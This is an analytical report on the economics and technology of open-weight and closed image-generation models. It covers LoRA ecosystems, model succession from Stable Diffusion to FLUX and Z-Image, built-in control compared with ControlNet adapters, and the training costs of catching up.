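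People can retrain a LoRA, and each one takes little compute. *Virtual Urbanism* (2026) describes nine LoRAs, each for a different area of Tokyo, that took about four hours apiece to train on an RTX 3080, a gaming card from 2020. At that rate, retraining all 242,118 LoRAs in Guo and colleagues' collection would take about 970,000 hours on one card, but if Runpod's figure is right, Civitai's users train that many new LoRAs in eight or nine days.

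The main obstacle is therefore the training pictures rather than computing power, because usually only the person who made a LoRA has them. Hugging Face has a field for naming a model's training data, but it is filled in for only 26 of the 23,947 models in Wang and colleagues' study. When makers lose interest, nobody else can easily redo their work. The large retrainings are harder to replace than a single LoRA, since they change the whole model and need far more pictures and computation.

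Know-how and software do survive a change of base model. Makers can reuse a good set of captioned pictures they have kept, and training programs add new base models without dropping old ones. In 2026 Civitai added the training program Kohya to its service, covering Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and its descendants, FLUX.1 and two newer models. Outsiders' skills and tools therefore accumulate across model families, but their files accumulate only within a single family.

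### Old models that people keep using

People have kept using old models after better ones appeared, as we would expect if switching means losing a library of add-ons. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL together had 5 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, compared with 1.2 million for the most popular FLUX model, which made much better pictures. Download counts include automatic downloads by servers, so they overstate the number of people, but this affects both figures.

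People kept building on the old models too. LibLib, a Chinese sharing site, gained 261 new LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in one month of summer 2025. The Tokyo study used the same model because it was easy to fine-tune and needed little memory. *Adapters as Data*, from November 2026, still uses it, four years after its release.

The adapter library is only part of the reason, since small models also run on cheap hardware. The two causes are hard to separate because a model that many people can run attracts more adapters, and those adapters give people a reason to keep running it.

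### Stable Diffusion 3 and the move to FLUX

In June 2024, Stability AI tried to move its community to a new architecture by releasing the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. In the company's tests, the model had done better than SDXL in most cases. Users soon found that it did poorly with body poses and with words that were rare in its training data. A high average score can hide such faults, which are serious for people who mostly make pictures of characters.

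The licence made things worse. In its July 2024 *License Update*, Stability AI conceded that the original commercial terms had caused confusion and concern, and that the model had fallen short of what the community expected. The new terms allowed free use for anyone earning under $1 million a year, with no limit on the number of pictures. The company also promised never to ask lawful users who kept to the licence to delete their fine-tuned versions. Without that promise, they would risk losing months of work if the company asked them to delete it. Digital Trends, which reported the change, described the model as "poorly received".

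Stability AI said that a much improved model would follow within weeks. Stable Diffusion 3.5 came out in October, by which time FLUX.1 dev, available since August, had thousands of adapters. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 22,135 models were built on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Quality and timing seem to have mattered more than licence terms. FLUX.1 dev had a non-commercial licence, though people could sell the pictures they made, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]* page. Makers of adapters accepted those terms because the model produced good pictures. Stability AI's new licence was more generous, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 still attracted almost nobody. Its pictures did not overtake FLUX.1 dev's in Artificial Analysis' ratings, so people who had already moved to FLUX had little reason to move again. Still, the licence dispute probably made Stability AI lose the two months in which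 it had no strong rival.

### From FLUX to Qwen-Image and Z-Image

FLUX then gained the same protection that had helped Stable Diffusion. Alibaba released Qwen-Image in August 2025 under a permissive licence, and Artificial Analysis rates it 47 points above FLUX.1 dev. Yet in the survey by Africa and colleagues, there are about 45 FLUX LoRAs for every Qwen-Image LoRA. Better pictures evidently did not make up for Qwen-Image's two disadvantages. It has 20 billion weights against 12 billion for FLUX.1 dev, so fewer people can run or train it at home, and anyone who switches from FLUX gives up a much larger library.

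Z-Image, a smaller model with 6 billion weights from Alibaba's Tongyi-MAI team, has been built on at a faster rate than FLUX.1. Wang and colleagues counted 830 models built on it by May 2026, about six months after its first release, or roughly 140 a month. FLUX.1 had 1,844 after 22 months, or about 84 a month. FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs' successor to FLUX.1, came out in the same month as Z-Image and had 116. These counts come from a community with unusual needs, but they suggest that the firm's existing following did not carry over to its next model.

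On the Hugging Face page for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1* collection, monthly downloads of FLUX.1 dev fell from about 1.08 million in October 2024 to 779,000 in March 2026. By July they had fallen to 620,000. In March, Comfy Org's *z_image_turbo*, a version of the fast Z-Image model packaged for ComfyUI, had 3.17 million downloads, more than twice the combined total for FLUX.1 dev and schnell. However, that total leaves out other packages through which many people get FLUX.

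Developers cannot easily control which of their models a community adopts. Tongyi-MAI's *Z-Image* page presents the slower, full version as the ideal starting point for the community, because the team did not distil it for speed, so it should train better. In August 2026 that version had 146 adapters and 34,000 downloads in a month. FLUX.1 dev, which Black Forest Labs did distil, had 42 times as many adapters within three months of its release.

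### How long a lead in users lasts

The ecosystem around a model can give its firm a lead in users that picture quality alone would not, because people choosing a model also consider the LoRAs, saved workflows and advice available for it. A rival's model therefore has to be better by enough to make up for what users would lose by switching.

Leads of this kind have lasted longer than leads in quality, where no firm has held first place for more than eight months in a row. Stability AI's newest open-weight models were the community's usual starting point for two years, from August 2022 until FLUX.1 appeared in August 2024. Black Forest Labs then led for 15 to 20 months, depending on whether its lead ended with Z-Image's release in November 2025 or with the download figures of March 2026. The end date is debatable because FLUX still had most of the LoRAs on Africa and colleagues' site in 2026.

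Older models have kept their lead longer than the companies that released them. Models derived from SDXL were still the largest group in Wang and colleagues' count, nearly three years after SDXL came out. But the people who maintain them are mainly the volunteers behind Pony and Illustrious, and their work did not bring users to Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Black Forest Labs tried to shorten the wait for a new library of adapters by releasing FLUX 3 Image Klein in October 2026 with first-day support in ComfyUI and a popular LoRA-training program. But makers of FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 adapters have to retrain them for the new model, and for the same effort they could move to a rival such as Qwen-Image-2.1 or Krea 2.

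## Whether leading models have absorbed these controls

FLUX 3 Image Klein also reduces the need for adapters. According to Black Forest Labs, it can copy subjects from up to ten reference pictures, place objects inside boxes that the user draws, and edit a photograph on instruction, all without an adapter. Closed models from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft now offer much of this built-in control too, meaning guidance that a base model accepts directly. Built-in control has replaced adapters for many everyday jobs, such as putting a product into a new scene. But in tests so far it follows exact outlines much less closely than a ControlNet does, and it doesn't let customers teach a closed model anything new.

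### How one model takes in a guide

A ControlNet is a separate network that adds corrections to a frozen model, and each kind of guide usually needs its own. With built-in control, one network does everything. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), a paper from Black Forest Labs, describes a model that receives the reference picture, the instruction and the noisy picture as a single sequence:

1. The encoder turns the reference picture into a latent.
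2. The program cuts the reference latent and the noisy latent into small patches, or tokens. In FLUX.1, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 tokens.
3. Each token gets a position $(t, h, w)$. The numbers $h$ and $w$ give its row and column, and $t$ is 0 for the picture the model is making and 1, 2 and so on for the references.
4. The program joins all these tokens to those of the instruction and runs the sequence through a transformer.
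5. It keeps only the new picture's tokens, repeats the process at each denoising step, and decodes the final result into pixels.

The reference affects the new picture through attention. Each token $i$ has a list of numbers called a query, $q_i$, and each token $j$ has a key, $k_j$, both of length $d$. The network computes

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

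and passes information from token $j$ to token $i$ in proportion to $a_{ij}$. The sum over $m$ covers the instruction, the new picture and every reference, so the patch where a dog's ear belongs can draw directly on the ear in a photograph. This takes a lot of computation. One reference of full size doubles the number of picture tokens and roughly quadruples the number of pairs to compare.

Training uses a single objective. Let $x$ be the latent of the desired picture, $\epsilon$ random noise, $z_s = (1-s)x + s\epsilon$ their mixture at noise level $s$, $y$ the reference and $c$ the instruction. The network $v_\theta$ learns to predict the direction from picture to noise by minimising

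$$\lVert v_\theta(z_s, s, y, c) - (\epsilon - x) \rVert^2$$

If there is no reference, the same formula trains ordinary generation from text. The formula is also the same whether $y$ is a photograph, a stick figure or a depth map. How the model uses each one depends on its training examples and the instruction, so one set of weights can cover many kinds of control. But if the model handles one kind badly, only someone who can train it can fix that.

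This design has two weaknesses. A model with built-in control has to learn which part of the guide corresponds to which part of the picture, whereas a ControlNet ties them together by adding its corrections at matching positions in the grid. The model also redraws the whole picture when it edits, so the parts that should stay the same are copies that can differ from the original. *Boosting Monocular Metric Depth Estimation via Bokeh Rendering* (2025), which builds on Kontext, notes that Kontext generates a new image for each edit instead of filling in a masked area. OpenAI has not disclosed how its current models work, but its advice to developers suggests that they have the second weakness too.

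### From separate tools to one model

Black Forest Labs first sold control as a set of separate products, released on 21 November 2024 (Replicate, *FLUX.1 Tools*, 2024). Fill redraws a masked area, Depth and Canny follow depth maps and edges, and Redux is an adapter that makes variations on a picture. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX.1 Tools* reports that Depth did better than Midjourney's comparable ReTexture feature in the firm's own tests. On 29 May 2025 the firm released Kontext, a model with 12 billion weights (TestingCatalog, 2025) that combined generation and editing. Other developers also began combining the two.

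| Date | Release | Control it added | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | FLUX.1 Tools | Separate models for masks, depth maps and edges; an adapter for reference pictures | Yes, dev versions |
| March 2025 | GPT-4o image generation | Uploaded pictures as references in a conversation | No |
| May 2025 | FLUX.1 Kontext | Generation and editing in one model | Yes, dev version |
| August 2025 | Nano Banana | Edits by instruction; several pictures combined | No |
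| September 2025 | Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | Depth, edge and pose maps as ordinary input pictures | Yes |
| November 2025 | FLUX.2 | Up to ten reference pictures | Yes, dev version |
| December 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 | Edits that keep more of the original's detail | No |
| April 2026 | GPT Image 2 | Reasoning before drawing, with several references | No |
| June 2026 | Ideogram 4.0 | A box for each element | Yes |
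| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 | Sketches and comments as guides, in ChatGPT | No |
| October 2026 | FLUX 3 Image Klein | References, boxes and editing in a model for home computers | Yes |
| November 2026 | GPT-Image-2.6 | Marks drawn over a picture to show what to change | No |
| December 2026 | FLUX 3.1 Image | Masks that limit which pixels can change | Only under a company licence |

In 2025 the closed models mostly took reference pictures and written instructions. OpenAI promised precise edits that kept details intact when it announced GPT Image 1.5 in *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025). In 2026 model makers added ways to mark positions in the image. The Sketch feature in OpenAI's Images 2.5 lets people draw the layout of a room, which ChatGPT turns into a finished picture. With GPT-Image-2.6, a developer can send a transparent picture with a circle drawn on it, and the model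 changes the object inside the circle. Runware, a company that resells access to many models, describes a more exact method for FLUX 3 Image, in which the user lists each element in the prompt with the coordinates of its box on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

Ideogram makes the strongest claim, writing that with its boxes "compositional control no longer depends on a ControlNet pipeline". That is fair if composition means where things go. But a box fixes only an object's position and size. Two dancers in quite different poses can fill the same box, and people used a ControlNet to control the pose.

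Black Forest Labs has since withdrawn FLUX.1 Depth and FLUX.1 Canny from its API. It left the weights on Hugging Face but no longer maintains them. Fill and Redux are unaffected. The company gives no reason, but its newer models may do the job well enough, or too few customers may have paid for the service. A business that called the Depth service has to rebuild its process, but a hobbyist with the Depth file can go on using it. Google's customers also had to rebuild when it retired Imagen.

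### Following a guide

The best numerical comparison of built-in control with adapters comes from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Let RGB Be the Language of Vision*. They gave three open-weight editors, with no extra training, a guide as an ordinary picture and a written instruction to turn it into a photograph. To compare their scores with published ones for adapters, they scored depth, segmentation and edges as Li and colleagues had for ControlNet++ in 2024, and used another established test for pose.

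| Method | Depth (average error, lower is better) | Segmentation (overlap) | Edges (F1 score) | Pose (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlNet | 35.90 | 32.55 | 34.65 | 69.19 |
| ControlNet++ | 28.32 | 43.64 | 37.04 | – |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 33.83 | 46.24 | 14.90 | 65.97 |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 37.55 | 45.82 | – | 68.09 |
| LongCat-Image-Edit | 36.50 | 46.37 | – | 55.54 |

All three editors beat both adapters on segmentation maps and came close to the score for real photographs, 50.7. On depth, they did about as well as the original ControlNet and clearly worse than ControlNet++. On pose, two editors came within about three points of ControlNet, but LongCat scored no better than Stable Diffusion with no pose guide (55.71).

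Edges are the exception, with Qwen-Image-Edit scoring well under half of what ControlNet scored. To check whether the editor was using the edge map at all, Yang and colleagues took it away. The score fell to 6.75 with only the caption, and was 7.79 with a written description of the edges. So the model got some information from the map that words could not supply, but not enough to trace it. The score counts matching pixels, so a line drawn slightly to one side may count as a miss. Such a shift would hardly matter for a poster, but it would matter to a designer whose picture has to fit over a technical drawing.

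The adapter scores come from older papers, so the adapters and the editing models were not tested under identical conditions. The editing models had several advantages. Qwen-Image-Edit is much larger than Stable Diffusion 1.5. For segmentation, the editing models also received fuller captions written by a language model, and Yang and colleagues found that these had a large effect on how well the pictures followed the map. They also acknowledge that some depth and segmentation maps were probably in the editing models' training data. These advantages make the older, smaller system's easy win on edges more striking.

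Adapters have also improved since 2024, so the gap between them and the general editors on tasks that need the most precise control is probably wider than in Yang and colleagues' table. However, no one has yet tested PixelControl, the 2026 adapter from Lin and colleagues, against the general editors.

The evidence for closed models is much thinner. *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025) compared OpenAI's model with ControlNet-based methods on five kinds of guide and judged the results by eye. GPT-4o matched those methods in many cases and did especially well when the guide left a lot open, such as when turning a rough mask into a scene with many objects. It followed the layout of edge and depth maps less closely and less consistently than ControlNet did. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash could not reliably follow any of the guides. *Preliminary Explorations with GPT-4o(mni)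 Native Image Generation* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about depth maps and included one picture in which the foreground and background had merged.

Both studies date from spring 2025, and OpenAI has replaced the model several times since. No published test appears to score GPT Image 2 or any later OpenAI model, or a current Google or Microsoft model, against an adapter on the same depth, edge or pose maps. Closed models may have since caught up on edges.

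### Keeping a subject the same

Closed models are ahead of open-weight editors when the user supplies several pictures and marks what to do with them. *VIF-Bench* (2026) tested eight models on 1,241 tasks of this kind. The closed models, which included GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, did better on every type of visual instruction. The open-weight models, which included FLUX.1 Kontext and two versions of Qwen-Image-Edit, clustered at the low end because they often ignored the instruction altogether. The best score for following the marks was only 5.67, which the paper takes as a sign that the task is still hard. The models all date from 2025, so the result does not cover FLUX 3 or GPT Image 2.

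*PROPS* (2026) tests the harder problem of drawing an object as it now looks after it changes during a story. A cup that chipped in one shot, for example, should still be chipped in the next. Three open-weight editors, including Qwen-Image-Edit, succeeded less than 2% of the time, even in the 2,118 cases where they had received the picture showing the change. Film-makers therefore can't yet assume that a model that accepts reference pictures will keep track of them.

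Neither benchmark shows whether adapters do better or worse at this, since both compare ready-made editors. There seems to be no published test of a current closed model against a LoRA trained on the same person or product. For some models, the only available evidence is the maker's own statements. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* reports that the model keeps a face recognisable through changes of pose and expression, but gives no measurement of likeness.

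References and LoRAs differ in principle. References have to be sent with every request, and both Scenario's *GPT Image 2* service and FLUX 3 Image Klein accept at most ten. A LoRA can learn from hundreds of pictures and keep what it learned. Ten photographs are plenty for a shoe, but they may be too few for a studio's house style, which is visible only across many drawings.

### Leaving the rest of a picture alone

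Researchers have measured drift in Google's models by asking them to restore damaged or blurry photographs, a task where almost everything should stay as it is. The usual score, PSNR, compares two pictures pixel by pixel:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between their pixel values. In *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?* (2025), the model fell more than 4 decibels behind the best specialised method when it enlarged photographs. Because the scale is logarithmic, that means about 2.5 times the squared error. In some cases it also extended the scene beyond its original borders.

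Its successor still varied from run to run. *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026) reports shifts in colour, scale and structure when the model was given the same photograph repeatedly. Explicitly asking the model to preserve detail helped in tests of 12 prompts, though some results were still unfaithful. Restoration differs from editing because the model has to invent missing detail, but a change of scale would spoil an edit too.

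OpenAI's own documentation is frank about the limits. A developer in the forum thread *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api* quotes its explanation that masking with GPT Image works through the prompt, so the model may not follow the mask's exact shape. Runware gives its customers the same warning about GPT Image 2.5, that an edit can spread past the edge of the mask. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* warns that repeated edits can change details the user meant to keep. It recommends pasting the edited area back into the original if the rest has to stay identical:

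$$x_{\text{final}} = m \odot x_{\text{edit}} + (1-m) \odot x_{\text{original}}$$

Here $m$ is 1 for each pixel inside the area to change and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. This needs a few lines of code and no access to the weights. It fails if the edit affects something outside the area, such as a shadow or a reflection, and it leaves a visible seam if the model has moved or resized the scene. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* still gives the same advice.

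Black Forest Labs sells the same safeguard as "pixel restoration", a feature of its API for FLUX 3 Image Klein that it says preserves unedited regions exactly. In FLUX 3.1 Image, the mask determines which pixels can change. People with downloadable models can do the pasting themselves, so the ability to protect part of a picture no longer separates open-weight models from closed ones.

Selecting the right things to change is a different skill, and closed models are not always better at it. *GenAI Image Editing Showdown* (Willison, 2025) describes how Shaun Pedicini gave seven models the same 12 editing tasks. One task was to remove only the brown sweets from a glass bowl. Qwen-Image-Edit did this, but OpenAI's, Google's and ByteDance's models did not. A single task is weak evidence, and all the models are now more than a year old.

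### What closed services still do not sell

OpenAI's table of settings for GPT-Image-2.6 has seven entries, including quality, size and how much the model plans before drawing. None loads an adapter or sets how strongly the model should follow a reference. A developer who wants the model to follow a sketch closely has to ask for that in the prompt. OpenAI suggests telling the model to preserve the exact layout, proportions and perspective, and to add nothing new. ControlNet users can adjust the strength of the guide and switch it off partway through generation.

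The largest gap is training on a customer's own pictures. Scenario, which offers GPT Image 2 to game studios and other businesses, states that the model supports neither fine-tuning nor LoRA training. Black Forest Labs, which also keeps its best models from public download, is a partial exception. It licenses FLUX weights to companies, which can fine-tune them on their own products or characters and run the resulting model on their own infrastructure, with help from Black Forest Labs' engineers. The price is not public, and such a contract is of little use to a hobbyist.

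| Need | GPT-Image-2.6, through OpenAI | FLUX 3.1 Image, from Black Forest Labs | FLUX 3 Image Klein, downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several reference pictures | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to ten |
| Boxes that fix where objects go | No separate setting | Yes | Yes |
| Unchanged pixels outside an edit | Customer pastes the edit back | Yes, with a mask | User pastes the edit back |
| Training on one's own pictures | No setting for it | With a weights licence | Yes |
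| Use on one's own machines | No | With a weights licence | Yes |

OpenAI's list also lacks exact repeatability. On a home computer, the same weights, settings and software will normally produce the same picture if the seed (the number that fixes the starting noise) is also the same. GPT-Image-2.6's table has no seed. In its guide, OpenAI instead advises developers to repeat each request and count how often the result is acceptable. A seed would not fully solve this, because the owner can withdraw the model. For developers who are changing versions after their old model has shut down, OpenAI recommends comparing the new output with saved pictures.

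A customer can send a closed model any picture as a guide, but cannot train the model to interpret a kind of guide its makers never thought of. People who have a model's weights can do this training. *CameraEditor* (2026) trains Wan2.1, an open-weight video model with 14 billion weights, to take a camera position as an input and re-photograph a scene from that position. Rival editors received the position as a written description. In blind comparisons, people preferred CameraEditor to Qwen-Image-Edit 52% of the time and the reverse 25% of the time, with 23% ties. Against Step1X-Edit, another open-weight editor, the split was 75% to 11%. The margin may owe as much to the difficulty of describing camera angles in words as to the new model, but that difficulty is the reason for building a new guide.

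Ideogram lists other users who need more than a service that turns prompts into pictures. Robotics laboratories and developers of self-driving cars need access to a model's internals because they build image models into larger systems. Firms that aren't allowed to send their pictures to an outside server need a model they can run themselves. Running one has become much easier. The home-computer version of FLUX 3 Image Klein makes a one-megapixel picture in about 4 seconds on an RTX 5090, a top gaming card, and in under 9 seconds on the cheaper RTX 4070.

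### Who still needs the weights

An online shop that wants its shoes shown on a beach, a marketer who needs a headline in one corner, or a family tidying up a holiday photograph no longer needs open weights for control. In 2023 each might have needed Stable Diffusion and an adapter or two, but a closed model can now do the job from a few pictures and a sentence of instructions. If the model spoils the background, they can paste the edited area into the original picture or use a service that does so.

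An animator who must match a drawn outline, or an architect whose picture must line up with a plan, should still choose a model with an adapter for that guide. Published measurements favour adapters most clearly for these tasks, and nobody has published comparable measurements for the newest closed models. The choice is less clear when the guide is a rough pose or the general depth of a room. Anyone with a few dozen typical examples can compare the two in an afternoon, and the closed model may well do better.

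Better built-in control changes little for studios with a private style, researchers inventing a new kind of guide, and firms that need the same result next year or cannot send pictures outside the company. They need to train the model, keep a copy of it or run it themselves. A large company can now buy that access from Black Forest Labs without the weights being public. The others depend on someone continuing to publish good weights.

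## What it costs to catch up

In November 2025, Tongyi-MAI estimated that the computing to train Z-Image cost about $628,000, which many companies could afford. The team could spend so little because much of what a leading firm learns reaches its rivals. They read its papers, hire its researchers, train on its pictures and download language models instead of building their own. OpenAI and Google also use frontier language models to plan a picture before drawing it, an advantage that is harder for rivals to copy.

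### Published methods

Rombach and colleagues put their code online when they published latent diffusion in December 2021, so other groups could build on it straight away. Researchers have since published the diffusion transformer and flow matching, and a new developer can now build much of an image generator from other people's work.

Microsoft used parts from other developers' models to build Lens, a 3.8-billion-weight model from May 2026. According to the Microsoft Lens Team's *Lens* (2026), the transformer follows the layout of Stable Diffusion 3, the autoencoder comes from FLUX.2, and OpenAI's downloadable language model GPT-OSS processes the prompts. To choose the autoencoder, the team trained small test models on 130 million pictures, using the autoencoders from FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.2 and a research project called VTP. FLUX.2's gave the best results and made training faster.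 Microsoft could run this test only because its rivals had released those autoencoders.

Even closed laboratories publish useful findings. Google reported in its Imagen 3 paper that training on AI-made pictures harms a model, and Tongyi-MAI built a filter to remove such pictures.

Training pictures are harder for rivals to obtain than methods. Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes filtering more than 10 billion raw pictures down to nearly 5 billion. Rivals cannot download that collection, even if they copy the filters. Z-Image's training pool included large copyrighted collections that Alibaba holds internally, so a competitor with the same budget and design would still lack that data.

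### Researchers who change firms

Rombach, Blattmann, Lorenz and Esser, four of the latent diffusion paper's five authors, later worked on Stable Diffusion 3 at Stability AI. Rombach, Blattmann and Esser then founded Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX.1. In Artificial Analysis' September 2026 ratings, FLUX.1 pro scores 890 and Stable Diffusion 3 Large, Stability AI's best model when FLUX.1 came out, scores 838. Its successor, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, came out two months after FLUX.1 and scores 839.

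The researchers' move put Black Forest Labs in first place within months of its founding, but it did not help the whole field the way a published paper does. The company kept its best model closed, and Stability AI stopped improving.

Besides losing staff, Stability AI had trouble paying for computing. OSnews, quoting Forbes, reports an internal forecast from October 2023 that the company would spend $99 million on computing that year. It had underpaid Amazon's July bill by $1 million and did not plan to pay $7 million for August on time. With those finances, it might have fallen behind even if no one had left.

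### The price of a training run

Estimates of Stable Diffusion's training cost vary with the price assumed for computing time. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, said that training took 256 Nvidia A100 chips and about 150,000 GPU-hours, worth about $600,000 at market prices, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*. *PIXART-α* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the same number of hours but a cost of $320,000, because it uses lower cloud prices from September 2023. GPU-hours are therefore a safer basis for comparison than dollars, as long as the chips are the same.

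| Model | Released | GPU time | Cost | Rate per GPU-hour | Rating, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 2022 | 150,000 A100-hours | $320,000 or $600,000 | $2.13 or $4.00 | 455 (version 1.5) |
| PixArt-α | 2023 | 18,000 A100-hours | $28,400 | $1.57 | – |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | September 2025 | Not disclosed | – | – | 944 |
| Z-Image | November 2025 | 314,000 H800-hours | $628,000 | $2.00 | 941 (Turbo version) |
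| Lens | May 2026 | 192,000 A100-hours | About $121,000 | $2.00 per H800-hour | – |

The figure for Lens is a conversion. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second and an H800 has 989.5 trillion, so

$$192{,}000 \times \frac{312}{989.5} \approx 60{,}500 \text{ H800-hours}, \qquad 60{,}500 \times \$2 \approx \$121{,}000$$

Real chips rarely reach their peak speeds, so this is only a rough guide.

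The cost of a given level of quality fell quickly after 2022. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, reports that the start-up Mosaic trained its own version of Stable Diffusion for $160,000 a few months after the original, and by May 2023 for under $50,000. Later that year, Chen and colleagues cut the GPU time for PixArt-α to 12% of Stable Diffusion's by splitting the training into three stages:

1. They started from a network that could already draw the object categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so it did not have to learn from nothing how pixels fit together.
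2. They taught it the link between words and pictures with captions that another AI model had written. In LAION, the web collection behind Stable Diffusion, captions contain 6.4 nouns on average. The new captions for their main training set contained about 29.
3. They finished with a smaller set of attractive pictures.

PixArt-α needed 25 million training pictures, against 2 billion for Stable Diffusion.

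Lens also relies on detailed captions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 described each of the 800 million training pictures in about 109 words. In a test with three small models, the one trained only on detailed captions followed prompts better than the two trained on brief captions and on a mixture. Microsoft's team left the cost of the captions out of its training figure, arguing that it can reuse them for later models. Even at a tenth of a cent per picture, the captions would cost $800,000, several times as much as the training.

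Published costs usually cover the run that produced the finished model, not the experiments before it. Tongyi-MAI's $628,000 includes $295,000 for training on small pictures, $285,000 for training on larger ones and on editing, and $48,000 for final adjustments. It excludes salaries and failed attempts. Stability AI's forecast of $99 million for one year's computing was 165 times the cost Mostaque gave for Stable Diffusion. That forecast also covered audio, video and 3D models, so the ratio exaggerates the hidden cost of an image model. Even so, a company needs more money than the final run costs.

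For $628,000, Tongyi-MAI built Z-Image Turbo, which matches the level closed models first reached about eight months earlier, in April 2025. It would still win only about one comparison in five against GPT Image 2. Size alone has not closed that gap. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 has 80 billion weights to Z-Image's 6 billion but is rated only three points above Z-Image Turbo, or 44 points above if the rating for Tencent's cloud version is the fairer one.

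### Training on another model's pictures

A developer can learn from a leading model without knowing how it works. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect prompts, or photographs with editing instructions.
2. Send them to the leading model and save the pictures it returns.
3. Discard the pictures that do not match their prompts.
4. Fine-tune another model on the remaining pairs, in the same way as on ordinary captioned pictures.

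Generated pictures are worth paying for as training data because they usually match their prompts, while captions on the web are often vague or wrong. 100,000 pictures from OpenAI's best model would cost about $21,000 at its September 2026 price of about $211 per thousand.

Owners try to stop customers from using their models' output to develop competing ones. OpenAI's terms have long barred it, and Black Forest Labs' non-commercial licence sets a similar limit. Even so, Tongyi-MAI calls the practice prevalent among academic groups with little computing power. Chen and colleagues used JourneyDB, a public collection of pictures made with Midjourney, in the last stage of training PixArt-α.

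AI-made training pictures help most when money is short. *Stretching Each Dollar Diffusion Training from Scratch on a Micro Budget* describes a model with 1.16 billion weights that cost $1,890 to train on 37 million real and AI-made pictures, and reports that the AI-made ones were a critical benefit at that budget. The model was cheaper than PixArt-α, but its images were further from real photographs, with an FID of 12.7 against 7.32 (lower is better).

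Large developers disagree about whether to train on AI-made pictures. Tencent and Tongyi-MAI both filter them out. Tencent found that they distort the mix of data and make training harder. Tongyi-MAI warns that errors can build up when models learn from one another, and that pictures may become more alike. Microsoft included public AI-made pictures in Lens's training set. GPT-4.1, a leading model, also wrote captions for the set, though the captioned pictures may be real.

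In theory, pure copying cannot take a model past its source. Let $q(x \mid c)$ be the probability that the leading model returns picture $x$ for prompt $c$, and let $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ be the same probability for the model in training. Training on the leading model's pictures in effect reduces the difference

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(x \mid c)}{p_\theta(x \mid c)}\right]$$

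This measure is zero, its lowest value, only when the two models produce the same pictures equally often. A perfect copy would therefore have all of the source's faults, and an imperfect copy would add its own. FLUX.1 dev, which was distilled from FLUX.1 pro, rates 49 points lower.

If the source's bad pictures are discarded, the new model learns only from the better ones, so it could plausibly beat the source's typical result. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) shows that making 16 pictures per prompt and letting an automatic judge choose the best gave most of the improvement that came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for pictures that a judge scores highly. But choosing among the 16 pictures doesn't help if none of them spells a word correctly.

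A developer can go further by using a separate model to score pictures during training. Tongyi-MAI trained Z-Image Turbo to match a 100-step model in eight steps, and also rewarded it for pictures that scored well with a model trained on people's ratings. Turbo rates 941 and the slower base version 876. But Tongyi-MAI was working from its own model, so it had the weights as well as the pictures. An outsider copying GPT Image 2 has only the pictures, and OpenAI replaced GPT Image 2 within five months.

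### Borrowing a language model

Older image generators process prompts with fairly simple text encoders. According to its model card (Ideogram, 2026), Ideogram 4.0 uses Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a downloadable model from Alibaba that processes both text and pictures. Ideogram trained the image network's 9.3 billion weights from scratch but did not have to build the model that processes the prompt.

The image network uses the language model's internal results and ignores its written answer. A language model processes a prompt through many layers. Early layers hold information about the individual words, and later ones hold more about how the words fit together. Ideogram collects the results of 13 layers. Lens uses four of GPT-OSS's 24 layers. If $h_k$ is the list of numbers for a word at layer $k$, the image network receives

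$$c = W\,[h_4;\, h_{12};\, h_{18};\, h_{24}]$$

where the brackets join the four lists end to end and $W$ is a matrix that training adjusts to make the result the right length. Microsoft's team kept GPT-OSS itself frozen, so training cost nothing extra to update it.

The team also tested whether a better language model helps. It trained four small image models that differed only in their text encoder, which was either GPT-OSS or one of three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. With stronger encoders, the models followed prompts better and trained faster. They could also take prompts in Chinese, French, Japanese and Spanish, although every training caption was in English. A developer can therefore save on translating captions as well as on computing.

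Ideogram, using a borrowed encoder, has competed with much larger firms in one specialised area, lettering. Its model card cites a blind test in which ten professional designers compared lettering by four models. They ranked Ideogram 4.0 first 47.9% of the time and Google's Nano Banana 2 first 30.0%. The test did not include GPT Image 2, which beat Ideogram 4.0 in Ideogram's own comparison.

### Planning before drawing

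OpenAI and Google use language models to plan pictures as well as to read prompts. Toback describes GPT Image 2 as breaking the prompt into parts, working out where each object goes, and checking the spelling. He does not believe the reported figure of 99% accuracy for text in pictures, and his test picture contained a building that does not exist. OpenAI has not published a test of what planning adds to ordinary pictures, so the best evidence comes from open models.

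Microsoft's team tried different language models for rewriting each prompt in more detail before it reached Lens, and left the image model itself unchanged. GenEval uses 553 short prompts to check details such as the number, colour and position of objects. OneIG covers a wider range of pictures, and LongText and CVTG test lettering.

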